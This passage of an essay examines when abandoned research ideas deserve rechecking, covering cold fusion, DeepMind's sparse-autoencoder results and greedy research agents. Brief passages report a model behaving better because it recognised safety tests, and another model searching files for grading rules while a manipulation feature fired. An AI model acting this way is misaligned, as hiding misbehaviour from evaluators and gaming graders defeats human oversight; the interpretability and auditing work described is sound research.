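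| Only ordinary helium, with all the energy going into the metal | About 4 × 10¹⁵ helium atoms in a wire said to have produced 43 milliwatts for 100 hours | 5 × 10⁸ helium atoms |

These are strong null results. Palmer examined a thousand biopsies with an unsuitable stain, whereas the neutron searches used detectors that physicists could check against real neutrons. The signal they were looking for was up to a trillion times larger than the smallest the detectors could register. The searches' power was therefore practically 1, and only a fault in the setup could have hidden the effect. The laboratories were unlikely to share a fault, because they used different equipment, including gas counters, silicon detectors and plastic sheets that record particle tracks. If each search had a 10% chance of being unsound, three independent searches would take even a 50% belief down to about 0.1% by the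 update rule in the first section.

Still, perhaps none of the cells was working during the searches. The panel conceded that believers can discount any failed experiment this way, so it would not say that all the claims had been disproved. It also complained that few of the groups reporting heat had looked for neutrons in the same cell at the same time.

The panel was more cautious about a separate claim by Steven Jones of Brigham Young University, who had found no heat but thought he had detected about one neutron every ten seconds. Most later neutron searches set limits at between a tenth and a half of his highest rate. His average rate was one-sixth of his highest, so several of these searches could not rule out the average. A search for the protons that should accompany the neutrons set a limit below 1% of his highest rate. The panel said that such tiny effects would be interesting if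 anyone confirmed them.

*Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that a July draft of the panel's report said no special programmes "to support new efforts to find cold fusion" were justified. The final version opposed special programmes and research centres but was sympathetic to modest support for well-designed experiments. That seems right, because it ended cold fusion research as a large enterprise but left an inexpensive way to return to it.

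In late 2003 a group of scientists asked the Department of Energy to look again at cold fusion. The department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarizes the opinions of 18 reviewers, who split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Excess power would not by itself establish fusion. Of the reviewers who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions, two-thirds did not find it conclusive, one found it convincing and the rest were somewhat convinced. Proponents cited helium in five of 16 cells that had reportedly produced heat, but at levels close to those in air. A real effect usually gets larger as experimenters learn what controls it, but most reviewers, including some who accepted the heat, said that these effects had not grown in more than a decade and that nobody could repeat them dependably.

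### Google looks again

In 2015 Matt Trevithick of Google assembled a team of about 30 people from several universities and laboratories, on the theory that technical problems might explain the earlier failures. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) put the cost at $10 million. The researchers agreed at the start to publish everything, including failures. In 2019 they reported in *Nature*, with the chemist Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia as lead author, that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. The null result was stronger for some of the three claims they tested than for others.

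The first claim was that nickel powder, heated with a compound of lithium and hydrogen, gives off at least 10% more heat than it receives. Berlinguette's group built four identical calorimeters, devices that measure heat, and designed the experiment to have a 98% chance of detecting a 9% excess. They ran controls before and after each test. None of the 420 samples produced excess heat. This is about as strong as a null result can be for those materials and conditions.

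The second claim was that palladium gives off heat only when it holds at least seven deuterium atoms for every eight of its own. The team got past this threshold just twice in several dozen tests, so it learned very little about what happens when the metal is that full, though it did learn a lot about how hard palladium is to fill. Earlier researchers had estimated the amount of deuterium in the metal from its electrical resistance. The team found that this method disagreed with X-ray measurements of the same samples, so some older reports of palladium with a very high deuterium content may be wrong.

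For the third, a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory repeated a 1990s experiment that drove deuterium ions into a palladium wire and had reportedly made tritium. They ran it for weeks and found no extra tritium, but the ions fused 100 to 160 times more often than theory predicted at such low energies (Greshko, 2019, *Cold fusion remains elusive—but these scientists may revive the quest*).

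The programme also produced better calorimeters, a better way to measure hydrogen in metals, ten peer-reviewed papers and three preprints. It was expensive, at about $1 million per peer-reviewed paper, though the Berkeley result may turn out to be very useful to physicists.

The team suggested that scientists had perhaps dismissed cold fusion prematurely, and Trevithick told Greshko that "nothing in science is decided that quickly". The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* goes further, arguing that academics have been wrong about the subject for more than 30 years. The speed of the dismissal is a poor argument, because a few days are enough to test for a signal expected to be a trillion times larger than the detection limit. The stronger argument is that nobody had properly studied palladium loaded with very large amounts of hydrogen. That is a reason to study the material,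 but it gives little support to the 1989 claims that cells produced watts of heat without the neutrons that fusion should have emitted.

### The 2025 result

Berlinguette's group published another paper in *Nature* in August 2025. It doesn't show that Fleischmann and Pons were right, although headlines about electrochemistry and fusion could easily give that impression. The group built a small particle accelerator that fires deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target, where some of them fuse. Physicists have known since 1934 that fusion can be produced this way. An electrochemical cell on the other side pushes more deuterium into the metal, which raises the fusion rate by 15%, presumably because the ions have more nuclei to hit.

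The original claim was that electrolysis alone causes fusion and releases useful heat. UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) explains that in the new experiment the accelerator causes the fusion, the electrolysis adds fuel, and the group counted neutrons and did not measure heat. The reactor puts out about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia. At that power, deuterium fusion releases about 900 neutrons a second. The physicists who monitored Pons's cells in 1989 would have noticed this much fusion, because they could have detected a rate hundreds of times lower.

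Research on low-energy fusion has continued. Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* describes an experiment at Berkeley and the University of California, Davis, in which fusion in palladium and titanium foils stopped declining once the energy of the incoming ions fell below about 2,000 electronvolts. The rate was more than 10¹⁸ times what theory predicts for isolated nuclei. Konrad Czerski, whose group in Poland had seen a similar plateau, thinks it comes from deuterium fusing at ordinary thermal energies. The American team attributes it to unusual effects in the damaged surface of the metal. If Czerski is right, fusion does in a sense happen cold, but far too weakly to produce the heat reported in 1989.

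### The ideas that stayed dead

Cold fusion is famous, which is unusual for a dropped idea. People mostly remember the ones that came back, such as neural networks. Judging dropped ideas by these cases is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the cases that passed some filter and ignoring the ones that didn't. Two celebrated revivals would be impressive out of 20 dropped ideas but close to meaningless out of 20,000.

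The bias also works in the other direction, because a good idea that nobody retries looks the same as a bad one. Suppose a field has dropped 1,000 ideas, 5% of them good, and its researchers retest one in ten with a test that catches half of the good ones. On average, they would see two or three revivals. They would see the same number if only 0.5% of the ideas were good and they retested all 1,000. But about 47 good ideas would remain dropped in the first case, compared with two or three in the second.

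The closest thing to a measurement is a study of papers that went unnoticed for years. Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, scored 22 million papers by how late their recognition came. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the best one, they divided the shortfall below the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then added up the results. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. One with no citations in its first ten years and 20 in the next scores 90. The scores formed a continuous range with no gap between ordinary papers and those recognized late, so Ke and colleagues concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. Many of the papers recognized late became important in a different discipline from their own.

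Ke and colleagues measured attention, so their results don't give the share of dropped ideas that were good. A paper can go unread for decades without anyone having tested its idea and failed, and researchers can drop an idea after a widely cited paper. A paper that nobody ever cites scores 0 whether it was wrong or overlooked, and most abandoned experiments never become papers. Measuring the share directly would require retesting a random sample of dropped ideas. If 100 such rechecks, each with a 50% chance of catching a good idea, found nothing, the share would probably be below 6%.

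### When a recheck pays

Whether such rechecks are worth doing depends on the share of dropped ideas that are good, *s*. Suppose a recheck takes *c* days, detects a good idea with probability *q*, and is worth *V* days of work when it succeeds. A bad idea passes by chance 5% of the time, and discovering the mistake takes *f* days. Rechecks pay for themselves when

*sqV* > *c* + 0.05(1 − *s*)*f*

so the break-even share is (*c* + 0.05*f*)/(*qV* + 0.05*f*). With the figures from the first section, *q* = 0.5 and *f* = 5, it comes to:

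| Time per recheck | Success worth 10 days | Worth 100 days | Worth 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 day | 7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 1 day | 24% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 20 days | Never pays | 40% | 4% |

If a recheck takes one day and a good idea is worth 100 days of work, at least one in 40 dropped ideas has to be good for routine rechecking to be worthwhile. If the recheck takes a month of working days, two in five have to be good, and routine rechecking makes no sense unless a good idea is worth much more.

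In the top row, investigating false alarms takes 0.25 days per bad idea and the rechecks take only 0.1, so making the rechecks even faster would achieve little. It would be better to rerun each apparent success once before anyone investigates it. If the rerun confirms 80% of real effects and its flukes are independent of the first run's, the break-even share for a 100-day prize falls from 0.7% to 0.3%.

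A laboratory can decide which dropped ideas to retest by looking at how good the original tests were. In the first section, an idea that started with a 20% chance of being good still had an 18% chance after failing a poor test, but only a 7% chance after failing a good one. If a recheck takes a day and success is worth 20 days, rechecking breaks even at 12%, so the laboratory should retest the idea if the test was poor and leave it alone if the test was good. It doesn't need to know how many of its dropped ideas are good, as long as it kept a record of how good each test was.

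Google's $10 million is harder to judge this way. If working cold fusion were worth $1 trillion and the programme had an even chance of finding it, the money was well spent as long as the probability that cold fusion is real was above 1 in 50,000. Three of the neutron searches would have lowered a 50% belief in cold fusion to 0.1%, which easily justifies the spending, but a 1% belief to about 1 in 85,000, which does not. But the $1 trillion is a guess, and a large enough guess would justify retesting anything. Ross Koningstein and David Fork, two of the Google engineers on the project, avoided this problem with a cruder rule that energy research should put 10% of its money into long shots, however large the potential payoffs look.

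## Sparse autoencoders, set aside by an interpretability team in 2025

In March 2025, a team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders, which turn a language model's internal numbers into something people can read. Sparse autoencoders were still popular, and the team had spent much of 2024 on them. It made the change mainly because they kept performing worse than simpler methods. The team didn't claim that they were useless, and nine months later it released a very large new collection of them.

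### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, and gives each concept its own direction, a particular pattern across the whole list.

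A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites the activations *x* as a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*f* = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

Training sets the weights *W* and the offsets *b*. The function σ turns small and negative values into zeros. Each entry of *f* is a feature, and the matching column of *W*_dec is its direction. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, train the network to minimize

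*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations, and the second is the number of active features multiplied by a penalty λ. Using one more feature therefore lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than λ. Older versions penalize the total size of the feature activations instead of the number of active features. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model has about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are active on a typical token.

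The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to find, so researchers have to name the features afterwards. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that researchers usually give a second language model some texts that activate a feature strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. They then check whether the answer predicts the feature's activation on other texts. Features named this way include "Byzantine Empire" and "meningitis symptoms".

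Researchers hoped that a complete list of such features would show everything a model was representing, including things nobody had thought to look for, and let them strengthen or weaken particular concepts. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that kept bringing the bridge into its answers. That April Nanda (2024), the head of the DeepMind team, wrote in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do basic science on them. In July Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free set of autoencoders, hoping that other researchers would use it to study problems such as false statements and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

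### Spotting harmful intent

No one has a list of the concepts a model uses, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found the right ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether their autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting when a user's prompt asked for something harmful, and reported the results in the March 2025 post.

The competing method was a linear probe. Like the output unit of Rosenblatt's perceptron, it learns its weights from labelled examples, but its inputs are a language model's activations. Smith and colleagues expected it to do well on prompts similar to its training prompts. But it might also learn accidental patterns in those prompts, so they predicted that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

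They trained both kinds of probe on activations from a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that had not appeared in training.

The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted it would do better.

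They also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations *x̂* to see what the autoencoder had lost. This lowered the score by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where the share of pairs the probe put in the wrong order rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. This probe could use every feature, so restricting it to a few can't explain the loss.

To make the test fairer, the team trained new autoencoders on real chats, which the original ones had not learned from. It tried several ways of doing this, but they closed only about half the gap between the single-feature probe and the linear one. The comparison still slightly favoured the linear probe. While inspecting the autoencoder features, the researchers noticed that one for question marks separated the two classes well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed such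 accidental differences before training either probe. Otherwise the linear probe would presumably have learned them too and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues wrote that these results were disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify changing direction. They thought the field had probably over-invested in sparse autoencoders, and doubted that the method would transform interpretability any time soon. But they were not committing to give it up. They said they couldn't confidently extend the result to all unfamiliar data, and that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They could imagine returning if someone made significant progress on the core problems, or if they found an especially important and tractable question.

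### The other failures

The broadest of the other studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, the researchers trained five ordinary kinds of probe, chose the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with a sparse-autoencoder probe added to the choices. With plenty of data, the new probe was chosen for 14 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly, presumably because some of its wins on the validation data were luck. The new probe also didn't help when data were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other, and it was often worse than the ordinary probes on data unlike the training set.

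In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels called these results "substantially more negative" than the ones they had posted a few months earlier. They still thought it was reasonable to pursue a more ambitious kind of sparse autoencoder.

Peng and colleagues recount that Wu and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on 500 concepts. Four simpler methods were better at detecting a concept in text, and prompting and further training were both better at making a model talk about it. Farrell and colleagues used autoencoder features to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, but simpler methods worked better.

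These failures are not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan, of the DeepMind team, also co-wrote the study of 113 tasks, and their teammate Arthur Conmy co-wrote the study on removing knowledge. Much of the testing also used Google's Gemma models. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Meta's Llama with another group's autoencoders, so a fault specific to Google's autoencoders probably doesn't explain the failures.

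### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments didn't test the main claims for sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, one that split activations into understandable features and missed nothing, might not produce probes that worked better on new data. In his view, the experiments tested a general question about interpretability, whether a classifier does better when it relies on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that they had become much less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

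Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of the failures as a whole and known defects such as missing features. The few successes seemed contrived to him or were all in discovery. If the method were as good as people had hoped, he said, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

The update rule in the first section shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose a useful autoencoder would beat the simpler methods in one study in five. Each loss then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.95, or 0.84, and four independent losses lower the probability that the method is useful from 50% to 33%. If a useful autoencoder would win half the time, the same four losses lower it to 7%. Nobody has measured how often a useful autoencoder would win. The studies also overlap, so both probabilities are a little too low.

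I find Nanda's view of the harmful-intent result more persuasive than Marks's, because the rebuilt activations had lost information that mattered. Marks is probably right about the smaller probes, though.

A feature can accurately describe what the model represents and still not match the line people draw between harmful and harmless.

### Finding concepts and using them

Peng and colleagues reply that the failures all involved acting on a concept the researcher had already chosen. An autoencoder starts at a disadvantage at such tasks. Its features are computed from the activations, so a probe trained directly on the activations has at least as much information to work with. Prompting is also hard to beat for steering, because developers train language models to follow instructions.

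An autoencoder can give researchers a list of candidate concepts when they don't know which one matters. Movva and colleagues trained one on news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how many readers engaged, and used their names to form hypotheses. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than the alternatives did, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Anthropic researchers used a closely related method on a model writing a rhyming couplet. After the first line, which ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active. This suggested that the model had chosen its next rhyme in advance, and further experiments confirmed it. An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work, because researchers can test the hypothesis without relying on the feature.

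The distinction is useful, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, and one of them, Movva, led the headline study. It also has exceptions on both sides. Nguyen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders made better detectors of personal information, a known concept, although they did worse on English-only data. For discovery, Kantamneni and colleagues found the same faults in their datasets by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest. Marks noted that a plain search of the training data had also worked well in an exercise where teams looked for a hidden goal planted in a model.

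The DeepMind team came to a similar view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which it published in December 2025, called sparse autoencoders "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but recommended building a dataset when there is a clear thing to study. The team had also seen another case in which sparse autoencoders did no better than a simple method. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in its safety tests, partly because it could tell that they were tests. The simple method was to subtract a direction that represented this awareness, which raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%.

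The team also criticized its own work in 2024 for mostly trying to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing what accuracy would be good enough. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) supports this criticism. It tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known, and three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but the result shows that an autoencoder can score well on reconstruction and still miss most of the features. Two papers from October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, add that features can hide several meanings or duplicate one another, and that good performance doesn't guarantee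 the same features will appear again.

### Still in use

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team released sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. Its technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that this involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. All six authors had signed the March post, and they gave "a surge of recent work" that used sparse autoencoders as the reason for the release. They also adopted a training technique that the March post had singled out as a promising sign. The team no longer treated sparse autoencoders as its main research subject, but it still thought other people should have good versions of them.

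Anthropic used sparse autoencoders in its safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and cheating on tasks. They sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where one of these features was unusually active. Another model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, and people read the most worrying. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while Mythos Preview searched the file system for the rules that would grade its work. Anthropic had not used this pipeline at such a scale before.

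This published audit relied on sparse autoencoders, mostly for concepts the researchers had listed beforehand, which is the use the 2025 results had discouraged. But it doesn't overturn those results. Anthropic chose the features by comparing pairs of contrasting examples, and could have trained linear probes on the same pairs. The system card doesn't compare the two methods, so the audit shows that sparse autoencoders can find real problems, but not whether linear probes, which need less compute, would have found them too.

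Sparse autoencoders also have a newer competitor. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like sparse autoencoders, this method rebuilds activations from something readable, but it uses ordinary sentences instead of a fixed list of features. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, but AI agents equipped with them beat the baselines at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Kantamneni, who had helped lead the study of 113 tasks, is the paper's corresponding author, so he moved from sparse autoencoders to a closely related method.

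Other groups continue to find uses for the original method, as in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The DeepMind decision therefore changed what one team pursued but didn't refute the method. The decision was reasonable, because the team had worked on the subject for more than a year, made a prediction that could fail, checked its setup for obvious faults and published what would bring it back to the subject. The team's newer practice is riskier. It aims to get good evidence on a direction within two weeks and to drop the direction if nothing looks promising, though it also suggests trying another approach to the same problem.

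### What would reopen or close the question

For detecting known concepts, the clearest reason to return to sparse autoencoders would be one whose features matched the linear probe's 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Marks suggests a different kind of task, in which no labelled data can separate the concept from something that always accompanies it. A linear probe can't learn to tell the two apart, but a person who can read the autoencoder's features might remove the unwanted one by hand. He and his colleagues had removed gender from a classifier this way, but deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had looked.

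To test discovery, researchers could plant faults in models and compare auditors who have sparse autoencoders with auditors who have only natural language autoencoders or only the transcripts. If the sparse autoencoders raised the chance of finding a fault from 50% to 75%, about 58 audits on each side would give 80% power to detect the difference. Human teams would struggle to run that many, but AI agents could. A clear improvement would justify training the autoencoders, and a null result across several kinds of fault would be a good reason to stop training them for audits. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the comparison should include some that leave no obvious traces in the training data.

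## Agents that keep or discard one change at a time

The Google DeepMind team now tries to get good evidence on a new direction within two weeks. Some research agents give each idea five minutes. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a small program that lets an AI agent experiment overnight on the training of a language model. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes a loop with four steps:

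1. The agent edits a single file, which contains the model's design and the training procedure.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It scores the model on held-out text.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old file.

The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Karpathy's best-known run, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. It discarded the other 680 changes. Together, the 20 improvements made a larger model train 11% faster.

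### Climbing one step at a time

A keep-or-discard loop is greedy hill-climbing, because it accepts only edits that raise the score. Like back-propagation, it can get stuck at a local optimum, since reaching a better one would require first accepting edits that lower the score.

Suppose change A alone lowers a model's accuracy by 0.2 points, change B alone lowers it by 0.1, and the two together raise it by 0.5. The loop tries and reverts each one separately, and never tests them together. An agent can avoid this by making both edits at once, but it has to guess which two to combine. Karpathy's 680 discarded changes form about 231,000 pairs, and testing them all at 12 an hour would take more than two years.

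The loop also never retries a good change that scored badly by chance, which is the hot stove effect, and it keeps useless changes that scored well by chance. *PACE* (2026) found that self-revising agents that kept every apparent gain accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were not real improvements.

Even so, the simple loop does well against more elaborate ones. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, with three attempts at each task and 100 experiments per attempt. All six used the same language model and code editor, so only their search strategies differed. Scores measured improvement over a starting program, as a share of the range from the worst possible result to the best. Autoresearch averaged 0.192. The AI Scientist v2 had the highest average, 0.193, using a tree search, which keeps several versions of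 the program and returns to the most promising.

Zou and colleagues think the greedy loop works when many small edits help and stalls when few do. When they divided the tasks this way, autoresearch came first on those with many easy gains and sixth on those with few. On one task, learning to represent images without labels, autoresearch gained 0.003 and The AI Scientist v2 gained 0.113. They divided the tasks after seeing the results, so their explanation is plausible but still needs a test on new tasks.

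### Slow starters

Critics told Karpathy that companies had automated this kind of search for years. One standard method, successive halving, also starts with short trials, but gives the better candidates longer ones. With 64 candidate settings, it trains each for one minute, drops the worse half, and trains the other 32 for another minute. It keeps halving the candidates and doubling the total time for each until the last two have had 32 minutes each. This takes 224 minutes of training, compared with 2,048 to train all 64 for 32 minutes.

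Successive halving saves computing time, but it can discard settings that start slowly. A setting in the bottom half after one minute is dropped in the first cut, even if it would be the best after 32 minutes. Settings with large models or low learning rates often improve slowly at first. A later method, Hyperband, reduces the risk by running successive halving several times with different lengths of first trial.

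Autoresearch has no second round, so a change that needs ten minutes to show its value is always discarded. This is fine if the goal is the best model that five minutes of training can produce, but it's a problem if someone later reads the log and concludes that the idea doesn't work. In a post quoted in Kahn's article, Karpathy wrote that laboratories would use many agents to tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". That is close to successive halving with model size in place of training time, and it would drop any idea that helps only large models.

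Whole search strategies can also start slowly. In the comparison by Zou and colleagues, The AI Scientist v2 needed an average of 16 experiments to beat the starting program, the most of the six agents, but still finished first. Autoresearch needed the fewest, nine. Across all 324 runs, those that improved early tended to finish higher, but the correlation was only about 0.29 in absolute value. Stopping slow starters would therefore save computing on average but occasionally remove the winner.

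### Ten weeks with one agent

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, studied how an agent behaves over a long project, which five-minute experiments on a small model can't show. They followed one agent for about ten weeks, over roughly 100 experiments and 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time, as it designed an image classifier. Most modern classifiers compare positions in the picture using attention, a mechanism that lets a model weigh parts of its input against each other. This one could only compare channels, the separate maps in which a network records different kinds of pattern. Few published recipes apply to that design, so the agent couldn't just copy one.

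The agent ran one experiment at a time, changed one thing in each, and kept the change if accuracy beat the current best. People set the goal, moved the project to harder data, and occasionally adjusted the instructions.

| Phase | Images | Experiments | Kept | Best accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 42 | 36% | 69.67% to 95.10% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10, with access to research papers | 21 | 38% | 95.10% to 96.59% |
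| 2 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes), larger model | 31 | 32% | 81.34% to 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 17 | 12% | 77.65% to 77.91% |

The first experiment added a standard component missing from the starting design, which produced 21.4 points of the agent's 26.9-point gain on CIFAR-10. The easy gains were over by the 14th experiment, and the next 29, mostly changes to settings, yielded six improvements totaling 0.99 points. If none of those 29 changes had had any effect, about three would still have set new best scores by chance.

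Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers, and the share of experiments that changed the code instead of a setting rose from 5% to 76%. They credit this access with ending the plateau. But they also changed the agent's instructions to permit code changes and encourage new mechanisms, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The rule depended more on whether accuracy rose than on how much. Four times the agent kept a change that raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or one more correct image if it used CIFAR's standard 10,000 test images. Once it discarded a change with the same gain. At the start of the CIFAR-100 phase, it discarded a change that had scored 84.11%, higher than anything it kept in that phase. The published log gives no reason, but the model may have trained for longer than the others or exceeded the size limit.

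### Three settings that reversed

Several of the agent's choices on CIFAR-10 turned out to be wrong on CIFAR-100. The three clearest involve Mixup (blending pairs of training images and their labels), label smoothing (training a model to be slightly less than certain), and drop-path (skipping random parts of the network during training).

| Change | Effect on CIFAR-10 (points) | Effect on CIFAR-100 (points) | Seed-to-seed spread above which the reversal fails |
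|---|---|---|---|
| Use Mixup | −0.68 | +0.77 | 0.25 |
| Use label smoothing | −0.13 | +0.30 | 0.05 |
| Remove drop-path | +0.46 | −0.60 | 0.17 |

Each effect is the difference between two single runs. The agent never repeated a run with other seeds to measure how much its scores varied, although the brief suggested this. The last column therefore works backwards from the effects to σ, the standard deviation of scores between seeds. The difference between two runs must exceed about 2.8σ to be significant at the 5% level, and both effects in a reversal must exceed this threshold.

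If σ is 0.1 points, the label-smoothing reversal could easily be noise, but the other two hold up. If σ is 0.2, only the Mixup reversal does, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because the −0.68 comes from an experiment that switched off both Mixup and a related technique, CutMix. When the agent later tried light Mixup alone on CIFAR-10, the score fell by only 0.27 points, which would pass only if σ were below 0.1.

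The three reversals are more convincing together because all three techniques discourage a network from memorizing its training pictures. Memorizing would have been a greater danger by then, since CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many pictures per class as CIFAR-10 and the agent's model was almost four times as large. But Safdar and Saadeldin picked these three because they had reversed. They also changed the data, the model size and parts of the training procedure at the same time, so they can't tell which change caused the reversals.

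The mistake had a large effect, whatever caused it. Restoring label smoothing and Mixup produced 1.07 of the 2.03 points that the agent gained on CIFAR-100. The agent retuned these settings only after a person told it to.

### Writing "pivot" and not pivoting

Safdar and Saadeldin found that whenever a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It didn't try another bold idea until a person prompted it. It also never returned to a version it had discarded, however long the current one had been stuck.

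The last phase shows this most clearly. The agent's best ImageNet result used a compressed form of attention that the agent had adapted from Linformer, a published method. Its next five experiments all varied this mechanism, and all five lowered accuracy, by 0.13 to 0.37 points. Meanwhile, it kept writing in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", and then proposed another variation.

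In the sixth experiment, the agent did try a different mechanism. The run crashed, and after the agent repaired it, it scored 0.52 points below the best model, the worst result of the six. The team stopped there. The agent had ignored its own advice, but there is no evidence that following it sooner would have helped.

Safdar and Saadeldin blame their own rules for most of the agent's caution. Any agent would have searched greedily with one experiment at a time, one current best model and no way back to an earlier version. They attribute the retreat after failures and the habit of relying on famous papers to the language model, because no rule required either. They call this split qualitative because they didn't vary the rules and the model separately. Their best evidence is the jump in code changes from 5% to 76%, which shows that the agent's proposals depended on what it was allowed to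 change. It doesn't show that looser rules lead to more successes, because the share of experiments that the agent kept hardly changed.

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports that its agents tended to stop at the first mechanism that looked defensible, after a single shallow pass. A prompt paragraph telling them to borrow ideas from other fields changed where they started, but they still approved their own results. An outside program that could refuse an agent's attempt to stop kept the search going, although in one run the longer search still ended with the original baseline.

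### Ideas that cluster

If language models prefer familiar ideas, running more of them may not widen the search much. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 research ideas from five agent designs and five language models, in 12 fields. Each agent started from five related papers, and the prompts asked for novelty. Tang and Yang converted every idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average distance between ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for the agents and 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from two different language models were 0.570 apart, so mixing models closed only about a third of the gap between agents and human papers.

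The agents also stayed closer to their starting papers (a distance of 0.322) than later human papers that cited them did (0.410). Some of this gap may come from style, since ideas that one model writes in one format will share wording. Style is less likely to explain why the agents' ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that were common in the next year's research, while the human follow-up papers covered 36.5%. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) found a similar trade-off. In its comparison, systems that carry out a whole project produced the most feasible ideas, but one of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original ideas.

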